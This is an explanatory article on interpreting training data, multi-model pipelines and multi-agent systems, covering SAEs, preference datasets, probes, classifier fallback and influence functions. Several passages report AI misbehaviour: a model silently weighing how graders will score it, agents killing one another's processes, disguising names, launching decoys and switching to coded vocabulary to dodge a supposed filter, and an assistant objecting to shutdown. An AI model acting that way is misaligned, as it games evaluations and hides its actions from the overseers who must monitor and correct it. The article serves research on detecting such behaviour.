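# Interpreting training data, multi-model pipelines and multi-agent systems

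## What can be interpreted besides a single model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why an AI system behaves as it does. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, instead use the word for a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision or the logic of a model, and keep "explainability" for the techniques that make this understanding possible. Many writers use the two words interchangeably.

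Most interpretability research explains one trained model at a time. A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, its weights, that turns an input into an output. Explaining it normally means finding which parts of the input, or which intermediate steps of the computation, produced a given output. For example, a bank may want to know why its credit model rejected a borrower, or a safety team may want to know whether a language model represents a request as harmful before answering it. Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. Researchers study the rest with post hoc methods, which leave the trained model unchanged and either compare its inputs with its outputs or examine its internal numbers.

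A model's behaviour may have causes outside the model. Every model is shaped by its training data, and many AI products contain several models that pass outputs to one another. Most of the tools for studying training data and multi-model systems come from research on single models.

### The basic tools

A neural network computes in layers, and its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it produces while processing an input. A large language model produces thousands of them per layer for every fragment of text, and people can't tell what they mean just by looking at them.

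A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher records the activations *a* for a few thousand harmful and harmless requests, then fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·a + b* is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless ones. Probes take so little compute that they can run on every request. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

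A probe also finds only the property its builder had in mind, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Training penalises both differences between the original and rebuilt activations and the use of many entries. As a result, an entry, known as an SAE feature, often matches a concept a person can name, such as legal language or a particular city. (An input feature, by contrast, is a measurable property of the input, like the borrower's income.) Researchers name SAE features by looking at the texts that activate them, and a name that seems to fit can be wrong.

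Researchers run a *counterfactual test* to find out what affects a system's output. They change one thing, rerun the system, and compare the results. They might raise the borrower's income, suppress one SAE feature, or replace one model in a chain with another. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a sound comparison needs many runs both with and without the change.

Causes also combine, and then someone has to divide the credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this in 1953, for players who win something together. The *Shapley value* of a part is its average added contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Let *N* be the set of all *n* parts, and let *v(S)* be the result when only the parts in *S* are present. Part *i* then receives

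$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what *i* adds to the group *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a credit model uses two input features, income and repayment history. It predicts a 50% chance of repayment with both hidden, 60% with only income revealed, 70% with only history revealed, and 90% with both. Income adds 10 points if it is revealed first and 20 if it is revealed second (from 70 to 90), so its Shapley value is the average, 15. History adds 20 points if it is revealed first and 30 if it is revealed second, so its value is 25. The two values sum to 40, the whole rise from 50 to 90. Ten of those points appear only when the model has both features, and the formula splits them equally.

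SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies this rule to a model's input features, but the same formula works when the parts are training examples, models or agents. In every case, someone has to decide what it means for a part to be absent, since a credit model, for example, cannot run with the income left blank. The number of combinations also doubles with each new part, so twenty parts already require more than a million.

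### Data, pipelines and groups of agents

Software engineers began studying whole systems, rather than just models, before interpretability researchers did. In 2015 David Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out that the code for training a model is a small part of a working machine-learning product. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of a textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, describes how more accurate models of customers' preferences at the travel site Booking.com did not reliably raise hotel sales and sometimes lowered them. The chapter also uses the engineer Geoff Hulten's example of a smart toaster, whose model might recommend a toasting time long enough to start a fire. A thermal fuse prevents the fire, so someone who studied only the model could not tell that the toaster is safe.

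In February 2024, Matei Zaharia and colleagues named the newer products of this kind *compound AI systems* in a post on the Berkeley AI Research blog. They defined such a system as one that handles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, search tools and other software. Zhu and colleagues argue that interpretability methods developed for static models are inadequate once a system plans over many steps and the effects of its early decisions compound.

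Besides a single model, researchers can interpret training data, multi-model pipelines and multi-agent systems. Interpreting training data means finding which examples taught a model a behaviour. The model's weights alone can't show this, because different data can produce the same behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos 5 gives an example. Researchers found from the model's activations that it sometimes considers how a grader will score its work, and almost never writes this down. To learn where the habit came from, they had to compare training environments, the automatically scored exercises on which the model practised. The habit was disproportionately common in environments whose graders a model could exploit. Influence functions can help answer the same question for individual examples, by estimating how a trained model would change if one example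 counted slightly more or less in training.

Researchers can also interpret a *pipeline*, a system whose components run in a fixed order, each using the outputs of earlier ones. The aim is to find which component determined the result. For example, one model might summarise a loan file and another decide on the loan from the summary. The second model's activations might show that it reacted strongly to the words "no stable income", but studying that model alone can't reveal whether the file supported those words or the first model introduced them in error.

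We can also interpret *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents may exchange messages or share an environment. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and the results of its earlier actions. The aim is to explain why the group did what it did. While monitoring its own internal use of Mythos 5, Anthropic found agents killing one another's processes. The agents were copies of one model working on mathematics problems, and a faulty set-up had sometimes started them in the same directory, with shared files and shared limits on their use of software services. Some gave their processes disguised names or launched decoys. Some switched to a "disguised vocabulary", wrongly assuming that a keyword filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down. An investigator who examined only one of these agents might have blamed a filter that didn't exist, rather than the other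 agents in the same directory. Anthropic observed this once, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts happen, but it does show that one agent's account can be wrong about what happened.

### A flagged request to Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, with safeguards lifted in some areas. Claude Fable 5, which had identical weights, went to the general public behind a set of classifiers. These were "separate AI systems" that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When the classifiers flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it.

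Suppose that, in the weeks after the launch, a user of the Claude app asked Fable 5 for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. According to the System Card and Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide for users, the request took this course:

1. A probe read Claude's activations on the request, as it did for all traffic.
2. The probe flagged the request as suspicious and passed it to a language model trained as a classifier. That model's verdict, combined with the probe's, led to a block.
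3. The app sent the request to Opus 4.8.
4. Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, and the app told the user which model had responded.
5. The rest of the chat stayed on Opus 4.8. To get back to Fable 5, the user had to start a new one.

Studying Fable 5 would not explain the wording or quality of that answer, because Fable 5 did not write it. In a sample record in *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, Fable 5 takes in 535 tokens (fragments of text) and produces none, while Opus 4.8 produces all 264 tokens of the reply. An SAE could still correctly show which features were active as Fable 5 read the request. Since the probe read Fable 5's activations, they help explain why the request was passed to another model.

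Predictions of a product's behavior from its weights alone can be very inaccurate. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic reported no separate cybersecurity results for Fable 5, because the classifiers fired so consistently that it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. A prediction of the public product's success rate from its weights would therefore be about ten times too high. The two releases also provide a ready-made counterfactual test, because comparing them shows the effect of removing the safeguards while keeping the same weights.

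Anthropic put the share of Fable 5 sessions with a fallback to Opus below 5% at launch. For the other sessions, the classifiers are no reason to study more than the one model. The share depends heavily on the kind of request. When Anthropic ran about 440 automated attempts to elicit misuse from Fable 5 with its safeguards on, more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus. But most of the company's alignment assessment tested the Mythos 5 model on its own. Anthropic expects the behaviour of the product as a whole to be "a mixture" of the two models.

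A single reply can also come from two models. The classifiers can interrupt Fable 5 halfway through a reply, and if the developer has switched on the fallback, Opus 4.8 takes over. When the software streams text to the user, Opus continues from the partial text. When the software waits for the complete reply, the system discards the partial text and Opus answers without having seen it. An accurate explanation of the reply therefore depends on a delivery setting outside both models. Long tasks can be split between models too. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in attacking a browser component, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. With a fallback in place, Opus would take over after Fable had already done substantial work on the task.

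Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that statistics filed under the model they requested will be wrong whenever a fallback model takes over. The response includes the name of the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model's text ends and another's begins. However, the marker is missing when the system sends a later turn straight to the fallback model, which it can do for about an hour after a switch. Refusals are also ambiguous, because either a classifier or Fable 5 itself may have declined. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professionals could not readily tell whether they were getting the stronger model, and it gives a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

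A record of which model wrote a response may not show changes made to that model or its prompt. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the original System Card on requests that could help to build rival frontier models. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective on these requests without telling the user, by methods such as altering the prompt or adding steering vectors to the model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. The response would have correctly listed Fable 5 as its author, but a study of Fable 5 without these changes would not have explained the altered system that produced the response. Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours, after a strong public reaction, and made these requests fall back visibly to Opus.

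Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again describes one underlying model in two forms, with the safeguards on Fable, but the routing of flagged requests has changed. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic's help page for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology, chemistry or frontier model development now go to the newer Opus 5. No model answers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic has also moved the boundaries of the flagged topics, letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. An explanation of the product's behaviour therefore has to specify the date as well as the model.

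The checks now cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, so a web page can trigger a switch to the fallback model even when the user's message would not. Bricken and colleagues note that when an application runs several agents at once, only the agent that meets a refusal switches, and the others stay on Fable. A finished document can therefore contain work by both models.

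## What can be learned by reading a model's training data?

Most training sets are far too large for anyone to read. The Allen Institute for AI published all the data it used to train the language model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 3.2 billion documents, which would take a person about a century to read at one document per second without a break. Nearly all of this is pre-training text, from which the model learns to predict language in general. The 1.7 million documents from post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, would still take years to read carefully.

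Researchers have to reduce the training data to a short list of claims, such as "many maths answers in this set end with the same sentence", and then read enough documents to check each one. Counting words takes little compute but misses tone and style. A language model can describe both, but it has to process the documents again for each new comparison. Sparse autoencoders instead label every document once with thousands of properties.

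### Turning documents into SAE features

Researchers normally use an SAE to explain the model whose activations it rewrites. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use one to explain text instead. The model serves only as a reader, and the text can come from anywhere, including a training set or another model's replies. The method has four steps:

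1. The reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes a document. At each token, the SAE converts the activations from layer 50 into 65,536 numbers, one per SAE feature, most of them zero.
2. For each feature, the researchers keep only the highest value it reaches anywhere in the document. If $a_{t,i}$ is the activation of feature *i* on token *t*, the document's entry for that feature is $v_i = \max_t a_{t,i}$. The resulting list of numbers is the document's *SAE embedding*.
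3. A language model names each feature after comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.
4. For most purposes, the researchers then reduce each entry to a yes or no, according to whether the feature fired.

The researchers compare two datasets by subtracting the share of documents in which each feature fires. If a feature fires in 30% of the documents in one set and 10% in the other, the difference is 20 percentage points, and the features with the largest differences are ranked first. To find what is unusual about one dataset among many, they take each feature's share in that dataset and subtract its highest share in any of the others.

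The same table of yes and no entries shows which properties occur together. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of features by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

Here *P(i)* is the share of documents with feature *i*, and *P(i,j)* is the share with both features. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only appear together. Suppose two features each appear in 1% of documents. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.01% of documents. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, the score is about 0.74. Many high-scoring pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers discard pairs whose labels have similar meanings.

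Researchers can cluster and search text with SAE embeddings by keeping only the relevant features. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings, whose individual numbers people can't interpret, sorted the solutions by subject, such as money or time. SAE embeddings limited to features about step-by-step reasoning grouped the solutions by how people had written them, for example with "First" and "Then". In a search for text from a model stuck in a loop, ordinary embeddings returned a document about repetitive loops, while SAE embeddings returned one that repeated itself.

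### Comparison with language models as readers

For easy comparisons between datasets, an SAE has no clear advantage over asking a language model. Jiang and colleagues compared descriptions of films from different genres, and chat responses rewritten in different tones, so that they knew the true difference in advance. GPT-5 graded how closely the SAE's top five features matched that difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The features averaged 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the two datasets and asked for the main difference, its answers scored 0.90 for films and 0.78 for tones.

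The harder test was to find what set Grok 4 apart from nine other frontier models of 2025. All ten answered the same 1,000 chat prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the 200 features with the largest differences into at most ten hypotheses, then checked every response against each one. Grok 4 asked for more context or clarification 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which ranked second. It also qualified its information as subjective or unreliable 20 percentage points more often than the next model. One prompt was a riddle that described eggs in a carton but ended with a question about a basket. Grok 4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket before, and answered several readings of the question.

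Jiang and colleagues ran two alternatives in which Gemini described the differences between responses prompt by prompt and then either summarised or clustered its descriptions. The clustering version also found that Grok 4 tends to close by inviting further interaction, with a gap of 46 points. So this finding didn't require an SAE. Across the comparisons of many models, though, more of the SAE's hypotheses survived the check, and the SAE needed far fewer tokens:

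| Comparison | SAE | Gemini, summarising | Gemini, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash told it is under evaluation or deployed, against no such prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The savings, measured in tokens rather than money, range from about 2 to 8 times and are greatest when the researchers can reuse the same embeddings for several comparisons. They don't account for training the SAE.

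The SAE had a clearer advantage over the language model in finding rare patterns. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts among 990 from the Pile, a public collection of training text. In separate trials, the planted texts were Croatian with many emojis, discussions of baseball in slang, or conservative economic opinions in academic prose. Each time, the SAE's candidates included pairs of features that matched the planted pattern. The language model's success depended on the order of the documents. In a larger test, with planted texts making up 1% of the data, the language model found the baseball pattern in all ten batches but the Croatian one in only one. At 0.2%, it succeeded once in forty checks. However, the researchers counted the SAE's successes using keywords for the patterns they had planted. An auditor without such keywords would have to pick the interesting pairs out of a long list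 of candidates.

### From the data to the model

A pattern in the training data may have no effect on the model. It may be too rare, or other data may outweigh it. Jiang and colleagues followed one pattern from the data into the model's behaviour, using Tulu 3, an open model made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples.)

The researchers took 10,000 of the fine-tuning examples and looked for prompt features that co-occurred with response features. Prompts with maths, lists or mathematical notation tended to have responses with a feature for "hope". The researchers read the examples and found maths answers containing the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that had written these examples. The language-model baseline did not find this pattern.

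Next they wrote new prompts that varied five features of the originals and gave them to Tulu 3. The model had learned the phrase and was especially likely to use it in response to problems that had several parts and included a character. It sometimes did so even when such problems were about coding. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant from the same base model, never used the phrase, which makes Tulu 3's fine-tuning data the likely source. A stricter test would be to remove the phrase from that data and retrain Tulu 3. Influence functions estimate the effect of such changes without retraining.

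OLMoTrace starts with a model's response and finds stretches of it that appear word for word in the training data. Scanning 4.6 trillion tokens for every response would take too long, so Liu and colleagues built a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The closest matches to a phrase are next to where the phrase would fall in that order, so a single look-up finds the longest match from each point in the response. The system keeps about one match for every twenty tokens of the response, favouring long matches with uncommon words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how much wording they share with the conversation. For responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds.

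In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the system traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the sentence was in the training data, but not that OLMo learned it from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating any match as a cause of the output. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

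Exact matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed a competing method by about 30 to 45 points on a measure of how highly the true source ranks. The filter might also drop Tulu 3's phrase, "I hope it is correct", because it consists of common words. Even a successful match wouldn't show which prompts trigger the phrase.

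### What SAE features miss

An SAE can only detect concepts in its dictionary. Of the 65,536 features in the Llama dictionary, Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many harmful features. That is a serious gap for anyone checking a dataset for harmful content. In a search of the Pile for sexually explicit text, the SAE method scored 0.06 out of 1, against 0.44 for ordinary embeddings. Smaller dictionaries miss more concepts. One for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features, recovered none of the planted patterns and had no feature labelled as Croatian or even Slavic.

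The feature labels also cause errors. When Jiang and colleagues searched the Pile for questions about programming, the closest feature was labelled as users "asking for mathematical or programming explanations". That search scored 0.20, against 0.76 for ordinary embeddings. The label also covers mathematics, and it describes chats with an assistant, which make up little of the Pile. A larger reader model helps only on some kinds of text. Features from the 70-billion-parameter Llama matched their labels better than those from an 8-billion-parameter one on chat responses, which resemble the SAE's training text, but not on biology abstracts or the Pile.

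Pooling also discards information. A document with one insult gets the same "yes" as a document full of them, and the embedding doesn't record how its features relate to each other. In a sample of 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language often occurred with features for race, gender and religion. A comment that quotes a racist remark to condemn it could produce the same combination as the remark itself, so someone still has to read the comments. The software limited the researchers to texts of under 2,048 tokens, roughly three pages.

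### Human preferences as data

Post-training often relies on preference data, in which a person compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Developers train models on these choices, usually without knowing what people were rewarding. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven such datasets. The researchers subtracted the embedding of one response from that of the other and trained a small SAE, with 32 features, on the differences. About four features were active for any pair. A language model named each feature from five pairs, and the researchers dropped any feature whose name failed to predict its activations on 300 other pairs.

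They then estimated how each feature affects the probability that response A wins:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

The function *σ* converts any number into a probability. The feature's value is $z_j$ and its effect is $\beta_j$. The constant *α* sets the starting point, and *ℓ* is the difference in length, which matters because people in many datasets favour longer responses.

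On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots and vote for the better response, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets, as many do, may be training a model on contradictory signals. Predictions based on features as simple as these improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as those of a reward model, a language model trained to predict people's choices.

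Movva and colleagues can't be sure that the features cause people's choices. Users may prefer responses with headings because those responses are also better organised, but a model can learn to use headings in either case. Retraining gives more direct evidence about the model. When the researchers relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, safety scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance.

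A model can't learn a preference about a quality that never varies between the responses being compared. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the model can't learn from people's choices whether they prefer formality. Two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style and in whether they answer at all. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses with diverse values, and those differ more in substance. A developer can check for such variation before paying people to compare responses.

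*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures traits that researchers name in advance, such as politeness, and finds that votes in general arena data barely favor less harmful responses, which fits the result on refusals. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the choices in preference data as a short list of written principles rather than as features. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* proposes testing whether a model has learned the preferences by training probes to estimate the feedback signal from the fine-tuned model's activations, then comparing the estimates with the real feedback.

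### When the data are secret

Most companies keep their training data secret. Outsiders can still treat a model's replies as a dataset, as in the Grok 4 comparison, but the replies don't show where a habit came from. If the weights from before and after fine-tuning are available, the activations may reveal more.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated texts through both versions of a model. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the change in activations at the middle layer:

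$$\bar{\delta}_j=\text{average of }\bigl(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\bigr)$$

They translated this average into the words it most resembled. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model generated text, which exaggerated the effects of fine-tuning. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. When the average was added and the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

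The researchers gave this evidence to an AI agent and asked it what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover. The first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%.

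These models had all trained on narrow material, such as documents repeating a few false facts about baking. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting, because every example shared a subject and the model could improve its predictions by always representing that subject. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten sharply reduced the traces. When half the documents were unrelated, the agents' average scores fell to 2 out of 5 or below. Broad chat training left few or no traces, so the method is better suited to detecting narrow data added late in training than to reconstructing the data behind a commercial assistant.

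How a behaviour enters training also affects how easily it can be found in a model's activations. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each show one of three quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched models with the same quirk on how often they showed it, then tried to find the quirk with four methods that read activations. The quirk was much easier to find after some training procedures than others, and was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original preference data, as might happen by accident in a real product. They trained another 96 models on replies from models that either had the quirk or were instructed to show it. These models showed the quirk about as often, but it was generally far harder to find in their activations.

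## How is a behaviour traced back to training examples?

Tulu 3 picked up the sentence "I hope it is correct" from its fine-tuning data, but many examples contain that sentence, and reading them doesn't show how much any one of them mattered. A researcher could find out by deleting one example, training the model again and measuring how much the probability of the sentence changes. That change is the example's *leave-one-out effect*. *Training data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, and most of its methods try to predict this effect without retraining the model.

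Let *f* be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular response. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the model's weights after normal training, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the weights after training on everything except example *z*, the target is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)$$

A negative value means that the example strengthened the behaviour. Measuring this directly for each of the 1.7 million documents in OLMo's post-training data would require training the model 1.7 million times. The value can also be misleading, because deleting one of a thousand near-identical examples may change nothing, even if the thousand together taught the model the phrase. Shapley values would divide the credit among the examples, but computing them exactly requires a training run for every possible subset of the data.

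### Influence functions

Influence functions, which statisticians have used since the 1970s, estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example counted very slightly more or less. They are a shortcut because they need only a single trained model and some calculus, whereas deleting the example would mean training again. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to neural networks.

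Training looks for the weights with the lowest average *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. Give one example *z* a small extra weight *ε*, and the best weights become

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Deleting *z* corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*, which cancels its share of the average. The derivation needs two more quantities. The *gradient* $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the list of slopes of the loss on *z*, one for each weight in the model. The *Hessian*, *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how quickly those slopes change as the weights move. At a minimum the total slope is zero:

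$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the *influence function*. Multiplying it by −1/*n* gives the estimated change in the weights when *z* disappears, and multiplying again by the gradient of *f* gives the change in the behaviour:

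$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, the gradient of the loss, gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian then determines how far the weights move, which is less in directions that would sharply increase the loss on the other training examples. Finally, the gradient of *f* shows whether that movement affects the behaviour.

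The formula is easy to check on a model with one weight, *θ*. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number *z* is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The best *θ* is the mean, 4. For the number 10 the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated effect of removing 10 is ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

The gap comes from treating a curve as a straight line. With extra weight *ε* on the number 10, the exact answer is

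$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\frac{4+10\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The influence function follows the tangent to this curve at *ε* = 0. At *ε* = −¼, the curve is at 2, but the tangent is at 2.5. For a mean, the estimated effect of removing one number is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true effect, which is 75% with four numbers and 99.9% with a thousand. Removing several examples at once widens the gap. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, but the two separate estimates add up to a drop of only 1.25. Researchers usually score a group of examples by adding up their individual scores, so this error grows with the share of the data they remove.

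Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on one misclassified test image, retrained the classifier without each in turn, and found that the actual changes closely matched the predictions. They also found that an influential training image need not resemble the test image. One training image of a 7 made the classifier less confident that a test image was a 7 because the two were drawn so differently, so a search for similar images would have missed it.

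### Coping with the Hessian

A model with *p* weights has a Hessian with *p*² entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, worked with models of up to 52 billion weights. The full Hessian for the largest would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert. The gradients are also hard to handle, because every training example has its own, with up to one entry per weight.

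The assumptions behind the derivation also fail for large models. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace *H* with *G* + *λI*, where *G* is the Gauss–Newton approximation, which leaves out any downward curvature, and *λ* is a small constant that guarantees an inverse exists. They estimate how the finished weights would shift to take account of an example while the weights and the model's other predictions stay close to where they were. This is a more local change than retraining would produce.

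Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian matrix. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as finding a gradient, and repeating the multiplication enough times approximates the inverse. They did this once for each behaviour, then compared the result with the gradient of every training example. But an accurate answer can take thousands of repetitions, which is too slow for a large language model. Between 2015 and 2024, researchers developed four main ways to avoid this problem.

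**Structured approximations.** K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015 to speed up training, assumes that different layers don't interact. Within a layer, it also assumes that the incoming activations are statistically independent of the gradients at the output. The layer's block of the matrix then splits into two small ones:

$$G_\ell\approx A_{\ell-1}\otimes S_\ell$$

*A* describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and *S* describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one matrix is multiplied by the whole of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would contain a trillion entries, while *A* and *S* contain only a million each. EK-FAC, the version Grosse and colleagues used, keeps K-FAC's main directions but remeasures the curvature along each one from data.

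Researchers looked for the pre-training texts that had led an assistant to object to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the passages ranked most influential merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the top-ranked passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The researchers searched only a fraction of the pre-training text and ignored the effects of fine-tuning, so they may have missed stronger influences.

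**Projected gradients.** Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, shrink the gradients until the matrix is small enough to invert. They first approximate the network by a straight-line function of its weights, with the gradients as its inputs. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it from millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand and roughly preserves the angles between gradients. If $\phi_i$ is the shortened gradient of training example *i*, $\phi(x)$ that of the output under study, and *Φ* the table of all the training ones, the score is

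$$\tau_i=\phi(x)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here a positive score means the example raised the output. The last factor contains $p_i$, the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example *i*, so examples the model predicts well count for little. The formula that TRAK starts from also corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed. For the four numbers, this correction divides −1.5 by ¾, which gives exactly −2. Park and colleagues left the correction out because it made little difference in their experiments. They average the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, because two training runs can produce different behaviour by chance. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves under simplifying assumptions that TRAK can scramble the exact ranking of examples but still separates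 strong influences from weak ones.

**Retraining on random subsets.** With small models, researchers can do without the Hessian and simply train many times. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. For each test image they then fitted a linear formula:

$$g(S)=w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i$$

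The datamodel *g* predicts how confidently a model trained on a subset of the training images will classify the test image, given only the list *S* of images in that subset. The weight $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of training image *i*, and a penalty pushes most of these weights to zero. The formula predicted the results of new training runs almost perfectly. For half the test images, it identified fewer than 200 training images whose removal would make the model misclassify the test image. The experiment was possible because each classifier took only about 17 seconds to train. A datamodel describes what a training procedure tends to produce from the data, so it may not explain a quirk of one particular model. TRAK came close to the accuracy of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

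A researcher can trace a behaviour by following the model through training instead of starting from the finished weights. TracIn, from 2020, compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the behaviour at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the results. SOURCE, from 2024, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

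### What researchers use now

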